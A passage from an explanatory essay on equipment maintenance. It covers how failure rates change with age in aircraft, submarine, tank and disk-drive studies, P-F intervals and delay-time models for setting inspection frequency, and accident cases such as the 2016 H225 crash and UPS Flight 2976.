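| US Navy, 1982 | Surface ships | 20% | 3% | 77% |
| US Navy, later study | Submarines | 12% | 17% | 71% |

The 8 percent for Broberg and the 3 percent for the surface ships are the remainders after subtracting Allen's figures. The submarine percentages correspond to 6, 9 and 37 of the 52 component types, so moving one type to another column changes a percentage by about two points.

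In every study, most types of item had no wear-out age, but the ships had more items that aged. Allen attributes this partly to corrosion at sea. The two Navy studies also found different patterns of aging, with marked wear-out more common on the surface ships and a gradual rise in failure rate more common on the submarines. That difference may come from how the submarine office counted repairs.

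The submarine results also support the explanation based on many parts. All the components in pattern B, which run steadily and then wear out, were valves or worked like valves. Those in pattern C tended to be more complex. Allen explains that each of their failure modes may have its own wear-out age, but these ages differ, so the component's overall failure rate rises gradually. The only component with a bathtub curve was an electromechanical device with numerous valves. Its early failures were mainly electrical and its later ones mainly in the valves.

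The studies agree least about early failures. A high initial failure rate affected 72 percent of United's item types (patterns A and F), 32 percent of those on the surface ships, and only 8 percent of those on the submarines. Allen points out that the Navy tests its vessels at length before they enter service, and that its maintenance database does not record failures during those tests. Many submarine components may well have had early failures that nobody counted. He also notes that electrical devices are especially prone to early failure, and most of the components in his sample were mechanical.

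### How much ageing counts as ageing

Real failure records never give a perfectly flat line, so analysts have to decide how steep a rise counts as wear-out. Much as United had, the submarine office calculated a failure rate for each age interval, usually 12 months. It then fitted a line through the results.

Allen put a component in pattern C only if its annual failure rate rose by more than 0.003 (0.3 percentage points) per year of age and age explained at least 10 percent of the variation in that rate. He considered a smaller slope too slight to count as wear-out, because even at 0.3 points a year, an annual failure rate of 10 percent would take 33 years to reach 20 percent.

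This test is sensible for a component that starts at 10 percent, but less so for a more reliable one. Suppose 4 percent of components fail each year when new and 8 percent at age 14. Their failure rate has doubled, but it has risen by less than 0.3 percentage points a year, so the component would count as having no relationship with age. The second condition can also exclude a real trend. When a component seldom fails, its failure rate varies widely from year to year by chance, and age may explain less than a tenth of the variation.

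The test suited the office's decision about whether to keep a scheduled overhaul, because a slow rise in failure rate seldom justifies one. The 71 percent is therefore the share of component types without a rise large and clear enough to matter to planners, and some of those components probably do age.

### Tanks and disk drives that fail more often with age

The US Army expected to keep some of its M1 Abrams tanks for up to 30 more years and wanted to know whether older tanks broke down more often. Peltz, Colabella and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Equipment Age on Mission-Critical Failure Rates*, studied 1,567 tanks from six heavy divisions, using records from April 1999 to January 2001. They counted failures that left a tank unfit for its mission and used a statistical model to separate the effect of age from those of location and distance driven.

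They found that failures increased by 5 percent, give or take 2 percentage points, for each year of a tank's age. Compounded at 5 percent a year, a 14-year-old tank would have about twice as many failures as a new one driven the same distance in the same place. At 3 percent it would have about 1.5 times as many, and at 7 percent about 2.6 times as many.

The tanks showed a steady increase with age, not a sudden rise at a particular age. This fits United's finding that few items have a marked wear-out age, but it rules out the stronger claim that age makes no difference to complex equipment. The RAND researchers warn against extending the trend beyond 14 years because almost none of the tanks were older.

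The researchers had about a year of data on each tank, so they compared old tanks with young ones instead of following the same tanks as they aged. Such a comparison can confuse the effects of age with those of design. For example, the newer M1A2 tanks had digital fire-control components where the older M1A1s had analogue ones, and the researchers could not fully separate the two effects in that subsystem. They also knew the ages of the tanks but not of the parts inside, because they had no repair records from before the study.

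As tanks aged, failures rose most in absolute terms in the electrical, hydraulic and main gun subsystems and in basic hardware. Age affected cheap parts more than expensive ones. In some subsystems the effect weakened or disappeared above a certain age. Peltz and colleagues think that by then crews had replaced most of the original parts as they wore out, so the parts in an old tank were no longer especially old. Drenick described how this process leads to a constant failure rate, and in these tanks it was only partly complete.

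Disk drives are another exception. In *Disk Failures in the Real World* (2007), Schroeder and Gibson analysed replacement records for about 100,000 drives at large computing sites. They found that replacement rates rose with age from early on, with no significant infant mortality. Many engineers had expected a brief period of infant mortality, then a low, steady failure rate for about five years. Replacement rates are not exactly failure rates, because operators sometimes replace a drive that turns out to work, but this would explain a steady rise only if operators also replaced working drives more readily as the drives aged.

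The tanks and the drives are reasons to be cautious about applying United's percentages elsewhere. A computing company with 100,000 similar drives doesn't need to know what share of airliner components wear out, because it can measure how age affects its own drives.

### Parts that never grow old

The main objection to the flat curves is that maintenance keeps equipment from reaching the age when it would wear out. If mechanics replace every valve at 160 months, the records look the same whether the valves would never wear out or would all wear out at 200 months.

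When valves are replaced early, analysts can still get the right failure rate at each observed age by counting each valve only for as long as it served, as United's analysts did with engines that had not failed. This works if the mechanics' reasons for removing the valves had nothing to do with their condition. If they removed the valves that looked worn, those left behind were healthier than average, and the curve will be too flat. Analysts can reduce this bias by counting such removals as failures. Nowlan and Heap's definition of failure allows this, since it includes detectable signs of coming failure.

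Equipment has to run longer than the oldest age in the records before anyone can learn what happens beyond that age. United let this happen when it raised its overhaul limits. The Navy also extended many overhaul intervals in the early 1980s, and most of the submarine components with no wear-out age had once had intervals half as long. Planners in the 1970s could not have known whether these components would wear out soon after the old limits. By the time Allen studied them, many had run well past those limits, and he found no marked rise in their failure rates.

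This answers the objection for ages up to the new limits but not beyond. Allen accepts this and calls the money the Navy no longer spends on overhauls "cost avoidance" instead of savings. His main example is the hydraulic cylinders that operate the torpedo tubes on Trident submarines. The Navy used to replace these cylinders every 160 months, but an engineer found that reported problems with the slide-valve cylinders did not increase with age, and found similar results for the other cylinders. He dropped the replacements, avoiding an estimated $2.3 million over the life of the submarines. The estimate depends on the trend continuing at ages nobody has yet observed.

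Most of the cylinders' problems were external leaks of hydraulic fluid, which had not yet stopped the tubes from working. Crews also already ran regular pressure and timing tests that could detect deterioration early enough for a repair. If the cylinders do begin to wear out at a greater age, these tests should reveal it.

### Repairs that reset the clock without a record

Poor records can flatten a failure-rate curve too. The submarine office knew when the Navy had carried out a planned overhaul, but a mechanic might replace most of a component after a breakdown without reporting it as a renewal. The database would then list a nearly new component as an old one.

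Allen describes two ways to deal with this. To learn how the component physically ages, an analyst looks for every repair that renewed it and resets its age to zero each time. To learn whether the planned overhauls are useful, an analyst counts only the renewals that the maintenance schedulers have recorded. The submarine office mostly used the second method.

The choice can change the result. When the office analysed a desurger, a device that smooths out pressure surges, it first counted only planned renewals and found a gradual rise in failures (pattern C). When it also counted some of the unscheduled repairs, it found marked wear-out (pattern B), because the failure rate of the device's rubber bladder rose sharply at 133 months. The first method counted desurgers with new bladders as old, which lowered the apparent failure rate at high ages.

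Allen acknowledges that this method inevitably softened some of the increases in his study. That may explain why he found fewer components in pattern B, and more in pattern C, than the Navy did in 1982. Some gradual increases may also have disappeared, which would make the 71 percent figure too high.

Allen's defence is that if unplanned repairs already keep a component's failure rate steady, a planned overhaul of the whole component would add little, even if some of its parts wear out. This is a fair reason not to overhaul a desurger, but the Navy could still replace just the bladder shortly before 133 months if failures cost enough to justify it. Allen himself recommends looking at each failure mode separately and, where one is related to age, replacing only the part concerned.

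In *A constructive critique of reliability-centered maintenance*, Sherwin (1999) uses the same point to criticise RCM. He argues that engineers should collect and analyse data on parts because maintenance acts on parts, and he says that books on RCM contain "some wrong ideas" that have held back progress. In *A review of overall models for maintenance management*, Sherwin (2000) adds that maintenance managers have outdated ideas about how much data they can afford to collect, now that computers have made collecting it cheaper.

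Nowlan and Heap keep age limits for single parts whose failure is dangerous, so Sherwin's criticism applies better to people who take the 89 percent as a reason not to look inside an item. A flat failure curve for a pump does not show that its seal lasts indefinitely.

### What holds for other equipment

The share of item types without a marked wear-out age (every pattern except A and B) varies least between the studies. It was 94 percent at United, 80 percent on the Navy's surface ships, 88 percent on its submarines and at least 92 percent for Broberg's aircraft. The samples came from different organisations, and the explanation based on many parts gives a reason to expect something similar in other complex machines that people repair piece by piece.

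All four samples came from aircraft or naval vessels with professional mechanics and long histories of scheduled maintenance. Allen's 52 component types were the ones his office had analysed so far, not a random sample of a submarine's components. A factory with many valves, belts and other simple parts could have a much larger share of items that wear out. So could a plant where corrosion or abrasion attacks most of the equipment in the same way, because the parts would then not fail independently.

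Some equipment, including tanks and disk drives, did fail more often as it aged. Under the submarine study's thresholds, a reliable component's failure rate could double over 14 years without being detected. The share of item types showing infant mortality also varied, from 8 to 72 percent, depending partly on when recording began.

The finding means that maintenance planners should not assume an overhaul age for a complex item without evidence from its own records. Even a truly constant failure rate does not mean they should wait for the item to fail, an inference Sherwin calls a fallacy. He mathematically modeled regular inspections of items that give detectable warning before they fail, and found that the inspections could be worth their cost even when the failure rate was falling with age.

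## Potential failure and the P-F interval

Inspection can prevent breakdowns even in an item whose chance of failure never rises with age, because it can identify the units that are about to fail. An age limit applies to every unit of the same age, whatever its condition. Inspection works only if the item shows some sign before it fails and the sign lasts long enough for a mechanic to find it and act.

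### Stress, resistance and the worn tire

Nowlan and Heap describe an item as failing when the stress on it exceeds its resistance to failure. Stress may include heat, vibration, abrasion and sudden loads. Resistance usually falls as the item accumulates hours, flights or landings.

An airliner's tire is a simple example. One function of the tread is to protect the carcass, the body of the tire, so that a workshop can retread it. The tire loses this function when the tread wears through to the carcass. The remaining tread is the tire's resistance to this failure. Each landing removes a fairly predictable amount, and a mechanic can measure what is left.

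The airline therefore chooses a tread depth at which mechanics must replace the tire. Reaching that depth is a *potential failure*, a defined, detectable condition showing that a functional failure is approaching. In Nowlan and Heap's illustration, a mechanic finds a smooth tread at the fifth inspection, and the workshop retreads the tire before wear exposes the carcass. The new tread restores the tire's original resistance to failure.

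The airline has to choose the depth carefully, because replacing tires too early wastes good tread, and if it waits too long, a tire may wear through before the next inspection. An age limit, such as a fixed number of landings, would make both problems worse. Mechanics would retread some tires that still had plenty of tread, and others would wear through before reaching the limit.

Correcting a potential failure still costs money, but it avoids the consequences of the functional failure. On certain jet engines, for example, turbine blades work loose in their mounts before they break away. The engine still runs normally, so the pilots notice nothing, but a mechanic can find the loose blades by turning the turbine slowly and feeling the blades with stiff rubber or plastic tubing. The engine goes to the workshop either way, but finding the loose blades lets the airline replace the engine while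 the airplane is out of service, before a blade flies off and perhaps pierces the engine case.

Nowlan and Heap use two nominally identical parts under similar stress to illustrate why they do not expect anyone to predict the age at which a part will fail. One meets higher peaks of stress, which wear down its resistance, and fails at 850 hours. The other withstands peaks at 600 and 1,120 hours, then weakens rapidly after 1,200 and fails at 1,300. An age limit would have to allow for both histories, whereas an inspector only has to recognise that a particular part has become weak.

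Some sudden failures leave nothing to recognise. Inspecting a sound fan blade the day before it strikes a goose would not help.

### From the first sign to the failure

Nowlan and Heap use a part subject to metal fatigue to show where an inspection fits into this process. Their diagram plots the part's resistance against its age and marks four points:

- **A:** The part is new and its resistance is highest.
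- **B:** A crack becomes visible. Resistance has already fallen somewhat, and from here it falls faster.
- **C:** The crack reaches the size that engineers have defined as a potential failure.
- **D:** The part fails.

The *P-F interval* is the time, or amount of use, between the potential failure at C and the functional failure at D. Engineers need the crack's growth rate to work out this interval, and mechanics then have to inspect more often than once per interval. Moving C closer to B lengthens the interval but shortens the part's working life.

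The 1978 book contains this idea without the name. Reliamag's *P-F Curve Fundamentals* traces the letters P and F to John Moubray's 1991 book on RCM, written for industries such as manufacturing, utilities, and oil and gas. It also warns against two misreadings of the curve. Some presenters draw it from installation to failure, when it should begin when a fault starts. Sellers of monitoring equipment use a single curve to show how early their product detects trouble, as if every machine failed in the same way.

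The P-F interval depends on the inspection method as well as the part. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* gives the example of a vehicle's exhaust. If a support bracket rusts through, the driver gets virtually no warning, because drivers do not normally look underneath, but a mechanic who looked could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. If the securing bolts work loose, the driver may notice vibration or noise for days or weeks. An exhaust's P-F interval can therefore be stated only for a particular failure mode and inspection method.

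A test that finds a fault earlier isn't always worth adding. Reliamag compares a test that finds a fault 1,000 hours before failure with one that finds it 800 hours before but also reveals other problems. It suggests that running the 800-hour test every 400 hours may be better than adding the 1,000-hour test.

### Three conditions for a useful inspection

Nowlan and Heap set three conditions for using an on-condition inspection, the scheduled check for a potential failure:

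1. Mechanics can detect reduced resistance to a specific failure mode.
2. Engineers can define a potential failure that an explicit task will reveal.
3. The interval between the potential failure and the functional failure is reasonably consistent.

In the JT9D engine on the Boeing 747, for example, 24 tie bolts hold an air seal in place between two stages of the turbine. If all of them failed, the seal would come loose and cause major damage. Individual bolts break first, and the broken pieces roll around inside the seal when the turbine turns. United's instructions therefore told one mechanic to rotate the fan slowly, half a turn at a time, while another listened at the tail of the engine for rattling and tried to count the broken bolts. The engine could stay in service with up to three broken bolts, but if there were four or more, mechanics had to examine it within 75 hours using a borescope,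 a slender instrument for looking inside a machine without taking it apart.

A broken bolt is a functional failure of the bolt but only a potential failure of the engine. The test gives no information about the engine's other parts. The instructions included a warning to mechanics not to confuse the rattle with the clanking of the blades.

Inspections that do not look for a specific failure mode can waste money even when they find faults. *The Introduction of the I-P Interval*, Douglas Plucknette's article for Reliabilityweb, describes a plant that bought regular vibration and other tests for hundreds of rotating machines without specifying which failure modes each test was meant to detect. The reports showed that nearly every machine was on its way to failure, so the plant replaced machines, only to find the replacements failing months later. One blower failed three times in 18 months because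 its foundation was too small. After the plant redesigned the foundation, the blower ran for more than four years without failing. Plucknette sells RCM training and was describing his own client, so this is an illustration rather than a test of the method. But the tests evidently warned of failures without showing what the plant had to change.

An inspection task with an explicit limit leaves little room for opinion. To check the brakes on the main landing gear, a mechanic measures two pins that get shorter as the lining wears, and replaces the brake assembly if either is less than 0.25 inch long. With approval, the airline can postpone the replacement until a pin is down to 13/64 inch (about 0.20 inch). By contrast, Nowlan and Heap think people usually can't judge by eye how long a used part will last.

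The JT9D's nozzle guide vanes, which direct hot gas onto the turbine, needed a more complicated rule. The gas burns them and hard carbon particles erode them. Mechanics first examined the vanes by borescope at 600 hours, and the damage they found determined when they had to look again:

| Burn-through at the trailing edge of a vane | Next inspection |
| --- | --- |
| No larger than 1/2 by 1/2 inch | Within 600 hours |
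| No larger than 3/4 by 3/4 inch | Within 200 hours |
| No larger than 1 by 1 inch | Within 75 hours |
| Extending to 5/8 inch from the leading edge | Within 30 hours, once only, to fly the airplane back for repair |

The inspections become more frequent because a badly burned vane has less time left than a lightly burned one. A single interval would have to be short enough for the worst vanes, so mechanics would inspect the sound ones far too often.

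Moubray's version of the conditions, which Gary West lists in an article for Reliabilityweb, also requires that mechanics can inspect more often than once per P-F interval and have enough time to act after they find a fault. A *usable warning* is a sign that mechanics can detect, that appears consistently, and that leaves them time to act.

### Calculating how often to inspect

An inspector may overlook a fault, so one inspection per P-F interval may not be enough. Suppose each inspection has a chance *p* of revealing a fault that is present, and that the results are independent. All of *n* inspections miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability

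1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one inspection finds the fault | One inspection | Two | Three | Five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 99.97% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

To reach a target probability *q*, the number of inspections needed is

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

If each inspection finds 80 percent of faults and the target is 99 percent, this gives 2.86, so mechanics need three inspections.

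All three have to take place early enough for someone to respond. If the P-F interval is *D* and the response takes time *r*, the longest acceptable gap between inspections is

(D − r) / n

With a P-F interval of 600 hours and 60 hours needed to respond, the time between inspections is (600 − 60)/3, or 180 hours. In the worst case, the sign appears just after an inspection. Mechanics can then find it 180, 360 or 540 hours later, and the last inspection still leaves them 60 hours to respond.

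A common rule of thumb is to space inspections half a P-F interval apart. At least one inspection then falls with half the interval or more remaining, and there is usually time for a second. In the 600-hour example, this means inspecting every 300 hours. If faults appear at random times, one time in five the second inspection comes less than 60 hours before the failure, which is too late. Inspections every 300 hours catch about 93 percent of faults soon enough, compared with 99.2 percent for inspections every 180 hours. For a cheap and harmless failure, 93 percent may be enough.

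For failures that could cause serious harm, West recommends a method from the US Naval Air Systems Command, which uses the same calculation without deducting time to respond. In his example, a structure held together by 12 bolts may collapse if four come apart. It takes two years to fail after the first bolt begins to loosen, and an inspector has a 90 percent chance of noticing a loose bolt at each inspection. West wants the chance of missing the problem to be no more than 1 in 100,000, which requires five inspections in two years, or one every 0.4 years. Under the half-interval rule, mechanics would inspect once a year and miss the problem one time in 100, a thousand times more often than the target.

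West calls 1 in 100,000 the acceptable chance of collapse in any one year, but in the formula it is the chance that every inspection misses a bolt that is already loosening. The yearly chance of collapse also depends on how often a bolt begins to loosen. If one does so once in a hundred years, five inspections give a much lower yearly risk than West's target.

The formula assumes that inspections are independent, and it can greatly overstate the share of cracks found when they are not. Suppose 80 percent of cracks form where the inspector can see them and the other 20 percent form behind a bracket. The first inspection finds 80 percent of cracks, as in the earlier example, but the second and third find no more, so the total stays at 80 percent rather than the 99.2 percent the formula gives. Inspecting more often would not reveal the hidden cracks, but a different method might.

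### When some warnings are shorter than others

The interval formula also assumes that every fault takes the same time to cause a failure, but engineers often know only an average. Reliamag applies the half-interval rule to a component that fails an average of eight weeks after a fault starts, and recommends a test every four weeks. Whether this works depends on how much that time varies from fault to fault.

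The delay-time model, which the operational researcher A. H. Christer proposed in the 1970s, deals with this problem. Christer and Waller (1984) applied it to industrial equipment in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems*. The *delay time* of a fault is the time from when an inspection could first reveal it until the item fails. In the diagram of the fatigue crack, this would be the time from B to D. The model treats the delay as random, with probability F(x) of being shorter than *x*.

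Redmond (1997), in *Delay Time Analysis in Maintenance*, derives the share of faults that cause failures despite inspection. Suppose inspections are perfect and take place every *T* hours, and that faults arise at a constant rate. A new fault is then equally likely to appear at any moment between two inspections, so the wait until the next inspection is evenly spread between 0 and *T*. If the wait is *x* hours, the item fails first with probability F(x). Averaging over all possible waits gives the share of faults missed:

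(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ F(x) dx

If the delays follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, then F(x) = 1 − e^(−x/m) and the share missed is

1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

The table compares this with two more regular sets of delays that have the same average:

| Time between inspections | Every delay equals *m* | Delays spread evenly from *m*/2 to 3*m*/2 | Exponential delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *m*/10 | 0% missed | 0% missed | 4.8% missed |
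| *m*/4 | 0% | 0% | 11.5% |
| *m*/2 | 0% | 0% | 21.3% |
| *m* | 0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| 2*m* | 50% | 50% | 56.8% |

Inspecting at intervals of half the average delay catches every fault if all delays are equal, but misses about 21 percent if the delays are exponentially distributed. In an exponential distribution, a few very long delays raise the average, so 39 percent of delays are shorter than half of it. Inspecting ten times per average delay still misses nearly 5 percent of faults.

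Inspections can catch every fault even when delays vary, but the planner needs a dependable minimum delay. The delays in the middle column vary by a factor of three, yet inspections every *m*/2 catch every fault because no delay is shorter than *m*/2. If delays range from 500 to 5,000 hours, perfect inspections every 250 hours will always find the fault at least 250 hours before failure.

Redmond also extends the exponential formula to inspections that find a fault only with probability *p*. The share missed becomes

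1 − [p(m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))] / [1 − (1 − p)e^(−T/m)]

The schedule of one inspection every 180 hours would catch 99.2 percent of faults if each took exactly 600 hours to cause a failure. If the delays are exponential with an average of 600 hours, mechanics find only 81 percent of faults before they cause a failure. About a tenth of the items with detected faults then fail during the 60 hours needed to respond, so the schedule prevents only 73 percent of failures. No schedule could prevent 99 percent of failures with these delays, because nearly 10 percent of the delays are shorter than the response time.

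Wang criticises the P-F interval for assuming a constant delay. This applies to the half-interval rule, but less to Nowlan and Heap, who ask only for a reasonably consistent interval and acknowledge that parts fail over a range of ages. But they give no way to calculate how much variation an inspection schedule can tolerate.

The delay-time model also shows that an item can have a flat failure rate and still give warning of every failure. Redmond considers a machine with many parts in which new faults arise at a constant rate *k*. Without inspections, its failure rate at age *t* is kF(t), which starts at zero because the earliest faults need time to develop, then rises and levels off at *k*. United's pattern D has the same shape. An age limit would do little for such a machine, but a detectable fault would precede every breakdown.

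### Warning times in hospital pumps

Wang reports a study that used an English teaching hospital's breakdown and repair records for two kinds of pump. The pressure transducer failed most often in the 105 volumetric infusion pumps, and the battery failed most often in the 35 peristaltic pumps. The researchers tried several distributions for the delay times, and the exponential fitted best for both kinds. The estimated average delay was about 57 days for the infusion pumps and 108 days for the peristaltic pumps.

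The hospital checked its pumps every six months. If the checks were perfect and faults were equally likely to begin at any time, about 70 percent of the infusion pumps' faults would have caused a failure before the next check. Wang calculates that the cheapest interval for these pumps was about 30 days, which would reduce the share to about 22 percent. For the peristaltic pumps it was about 70 days, which would reduce the share from about 52 to 27 percent.

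These intervals minimize cost rather than risk, and they depend on how much a failure costs. Staff estimated that an infusion pump failure costs £2,000, compared with £15 for a check and £50 for repairing a fault found in time. They found the failure cost extremely difficult to estimate, because a pump that stops when a patient needs it can do harm that far exceeds the pump's price. Wang acknowledges that a different estimate would have changed the recommendation.

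Inspections can save money even if many faults still cause breakdowns. In one of Redmond's numerical examples, a breakdown costs 0.5 units, an inspection 0.3, and repairing a fault found by inspection 0.2. If time is measured in days, a new fault arises every two days on average and takes an average of five days to cause a breakdown. If inspections are perfect, inspecting every 5.1 days is cheapest. About 37 percent of faults still cause breakdowns, but the total cost is about 0.20 units per day, compared with 0.25 without inspections. If an inspection finds only 70 percent of the faults present, the cheapest interval falls slightly, to 4.7 days.

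When a missed fault could kill someone, Nowlan and Heap accept an inspection only if it minimises the chance that the failure will occur. A cost saving would justify inspecting the machine in Redmond's example, but it would not justify relying on the same schedule to prevent a crash.

The calculations also assume that the repair removes the problem. According to *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019), most analyses using the delay-time model assume that maintenance leaves the system as good as new. Real repairs often leave it somewhere between new and its condition before the repair, as happened at the plant with the badly mounted blower. Wang also reports that almost none of the case studies using the model supported the assumption that inspections are perfect.

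### Measuring a warning that nobody saw begin

Mechanics know when a machine failed but rarely know when the fault could first have been seen, so Christer and Waller asked them to estimate this. When a machine broke down, the mechanic estimated how long ago an inspection could have revealed the fault. When an inspection found a fault, the mechanic estimated both how long ago it could have been found and how much longer the machine could have run before it needed repair. The sum of these two estimates was the estimated delay time.

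They used this approach on a canning line that was inspected daily. Redmond reports that the resulting model accurately predicted the share of faults that became breakdowns and recommended an interval close to the existing one. This is encouraging, but it mainly tests the model at an interval the plant already used.

Wang writes that mechanics filling in the forms on their own became confused, and that even experts struggled to estimate a quantity they could not observe. In a later method, analysts ask them for things they can count, such as how many failures occur between inspections and how many faults an inspection usually finds, then work out which delay times would produce those numbers. Where records are good enough, as at the hospital, analysts can estimate the delay times from the records alone.

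Redmond warns that a bias arises when analysts learn the delays of only some faults. If inspections are perfect, any fault that causes a breakdown must have had a delay shorter than the gap between inspections, or a mechanic would have found it. Faults with long delays are more likely to be present when a mechanic looks, so they are overrepresented among the faults found at inspections.

The effect can be large. Suppose delays are exponential with an average of 600 hours and mechanics inspect every 300 hours. The faults that cause breakdowns have an average delay of 92 hours, while those found at inspections would have had an average delay of 738 hours if left unrepaired. An analyst who studied only the breakdowns would underestimate the warning time, and one who studied only the inspection reports would overestimate it and set the inspections too far apart. Redmond adjusts the estimates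 to correct for this selection bias.

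## How often failures give a usable warning

A P-F interval exists only if a failure has a beginning that someone can detect. Some failures have none, and an item's age curve does not show which ones. Nowlan and Heap list two separate things to consider when choosing a task: how the item's reliability changes with age, and whether mechanics can see that its resistance to failure has fallen. Either can be true without the other, so there are four cases:

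| | A detectable sign comes first | No detectable sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Chance of failure rises with age** | An airliner's tire | A turbine disk whose cracks stay too small to find |
| **Chance of failure does not rise with age** | A bearing that fails at no typical age but vibrates first | An engine that swallows a goose |

For the tire, an airline could use either an age limit or an inspection. The bearing may begin to fail after 500 hours or after 15,000, so an age limit would be useless, but a vibration test could find the fault in time. The airline has to retire every disk at a fixed age because an inspection would reveal nothing. Neither an age limit nor an inspection would prevent damage from the goose.

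The table classifies failure modes, and a complex item such as a jet engine can have some in every cell. A better test can move a failure mode from the right column to the left.

### What the 89 percent leaves open

United's figure of 89 percent concerns only the rows of this table. Suppose an airline has two kinds of pump. The first fails only from power surges, on average once per 10,000 hours. In the second, a bearing fault begins at random, also once per 10,000 hours on average. The bearing then vibrates for exactly 300 hours before it seizes.

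After the first 300 hours, both kinds of pump have the same flat failure curve, and United's analysts would have counted both among the 89 percent. But a reliable vibration test every 100 hours would find every failing bearing, while giving no warning that a surge was about to destroy a pump.

For the second kind of pump, age is almost no help in deciding which units to repair, because a pump of any age over 300 hours has about a 1 percent chance of failing in the next 100 hours. The vibration test shows which of these pumps are at risk. About 3 percent of them are vibrating, and about a third of those will fail within 100 hours, while none of the others will. The overall chance is still 3 percent × 1/3, or 1 percent.

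The share of failures that come without warning could therefore be anything from zero to 100 percent, both among the 89 percent of item types with no wear-out age and among the other 11 percent. This is easy to miss because engineers often call failures with a flat curve "random". They mean that the item's age does not help to predict the failure, but people tend to think they mean that nothing can help to predict it.

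### How often a sign comes first

The evidence on this second question is much thinner. Engineers usually quote John Moubray's estimate, from his book on RCM, that condition monitoring, meaning specialised techniques such as vibration or oil analysis, is technically feasible for no more than 20 percent of failure modes and worth doing for fewer than half of those. When he adds simpler checks, including what mechanics can see, hear, feel or smell, the share rises to between 25 and 35 percent.

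This share appears to be a rule of thumb from Moubray's experience of applying RCM in industry. He does not present it as a survey result, so there is no sample to examine and no way to tell how much the share differs between a paper mill and an airliner. Some of the remaining failure modes also give a sign, but it is too brief or too inconsistent to use.

The estimate is a share of failure modes and, like United's percentages, does not measure the share of failures. If only two of a machine's ten failure modes give usable warning but those two cause 80 of its 100 breakdowns, inspection could still prevent most of the breakdowns.

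Computing companies can count failures directly, because they own many similar disk drives that log their own errors. Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso studied more than 100,000 drives at Google in *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* (2007). The drives kept these logs under a standard called SMART, and four of the counts were strongly associated with failure. One counted scan errors, which a drive records when it checks its surface and finds a spot it can't read. The other three counted areas of the disk that the drive had replaced with spares or was treating as suspect.

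A drive was 39 times more likely to fail in the 60 days after its first scan error than a drive with no such error. But more than 56 percent of the drives that failed had a zero count on all four strong signals, so even a perfect analyst using those signals would have missed over half the failures. More than 36 percent had a zero count on every SMART measure the researchers examined apart from temperature. The share of failures with a usable warning must have been smaller than the share with any warning, because a drive that logged its first error an hour before it died counts as having given a sign.

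The online storage company Backblaze (2016) reported a more favourable figure in *What SMART Stats Tell Us About Hard Drives*. Of its failed drives, 76.7 percent had a count above zero on at least one of five SMART measures, so about 23 percent failed without any of these signs. But Backblaze partly relies on SMART readings to decide when a drive has failed, which raises the share of recorded failures that seem to come with a warning.

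Backblaze also reported that 4.2 percent of healthy drives showed the same signs. Because most drives are healthy, even this low rate produces many false warnings. If a company has 10,000 drives and 200 of them fail in a year, then at Backblaze's rates about 153 of the failing drives would show a sign, and so would about 412 of the 9,800 that keep working. About 27 percent of the drives with a sign would be failing. Replacing every drive with a sign might still make sense for a company that stores irreplaceable data, but it would discard nearly three working drives for each failing one.

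Adding other measurements can help. In *Making Disk Failure Predictions SMARTer!*, Lu, Luo, Patel and colleagues (2020) combined SMART data with each drive's speed and its location in the data centre. Using records from more than 380,000 drives, they predicted failures ten days ahead with an F-measure of 0.95 out of 1, a score that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alerts that were correct. The result comes from one operator, so it may not hold for other companies' drives. But it suggests that many drives in the Google study that seemed to fail without warning might have shown a sign on a different measurement.

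### The 2016 helicopter crash in Norway

On April 29, 2016, the main rotor came off an Airbus H225 helicopter carrying oil workers from a North Sea platform to Bergen. All 13 people aboard died. In its 2018 final report, the Accident Investigation Board Norway traced the crash to one of eight small gears, called planet gears, in the second stage of the main gearbox. A fatigue crack started at a tiny pit in the bearing surface inside the gear and grew beneath the surface until the gear broke.

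The helicopter had two systems for detecting gearbox trouble. Magnetic plugs collected metal particles from the oil, since a failing gear or bearing usually sheds flakes from its surface, and sensors recorded vibration. Neither gave the crew or mechanics a usable warning. Because the crack grew below the surface, it released little metal, and the investigators concluded that the existing monitoring was unlikely to detect such a crack.

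The plugs worked well for a different failure mode. Metal in the oil is a good sign that a surface is breaking up, and engineers had expected a damaged planet gear to break up that way. A similar gear had failed in 2009 on a related helicopter, the AS332 L2, which crashed off Scotland and killed 16 people. Mechanics had found a single metal particle about 36 flying hours before that crash, but they found none before the 2016 failure. A sign that appears before one failure but not the next doesn't meet the requirement of consistency, however well the detector works.

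### UPS Flight 2976

On November 4, 2025, an MD-11 freighter lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was still investigating on the first anniversary, according to LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*, so the board's account of the cause is provisional.

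Each wing engine on an MD-11 hangs from a structure called a pylon. At the rear of the pylon, two metal lugs hold a single bearing, and a bolt through the bearing attaches them to the wing. The bearing is a steel ball inside a ring, or race. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* of January 2026 reports that fatigue cracks had started all the way around a groove on the inside of the ring and covered about 75 percent of the surface where it eventually broke. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) describes evidence from an NTSB hearing in May 2026 showing that a broken ring could change the load on the lugs and crack them.

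The pilots had no warning. The flight recorder, which tracked about 450 measurements, showed normal performance until about 20 seconds before the data ended. Mechanics, however, could look for a broken ring, because a ring that cracks all the way round splits into two pieces, which slide apart and stick out beyond the lugs. Operators had found broken rings on other MD-11s this way, and investigators counted ten earlier cases. A broken ring is a functional failure of the ring but only a potential failure of the engine mount, much as a few broken tie bolts are only a potential failure of a JT9D engine.

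Nobody found it on this aircraft partly because of the inspection schedule. The most thorough check of the lugs, a special detailed inspection, was not due until an MD-11 had made a set number of flights, or cycles. In 2014 Boeing, which had taken over the aircraft's original manufacturer, applied to raise that threshold, and the FAA agreed.

| Flight cycles | What happened or was due |
| --- | --- |
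| 6,058 | A mechanic finds a broken ring and a cracked lug on another MD-11 (2007) |
| 13,650 | A ring fracture reported in 2009 |
| 19,900 | Original threshold for the special detailed inspection of the lugs |
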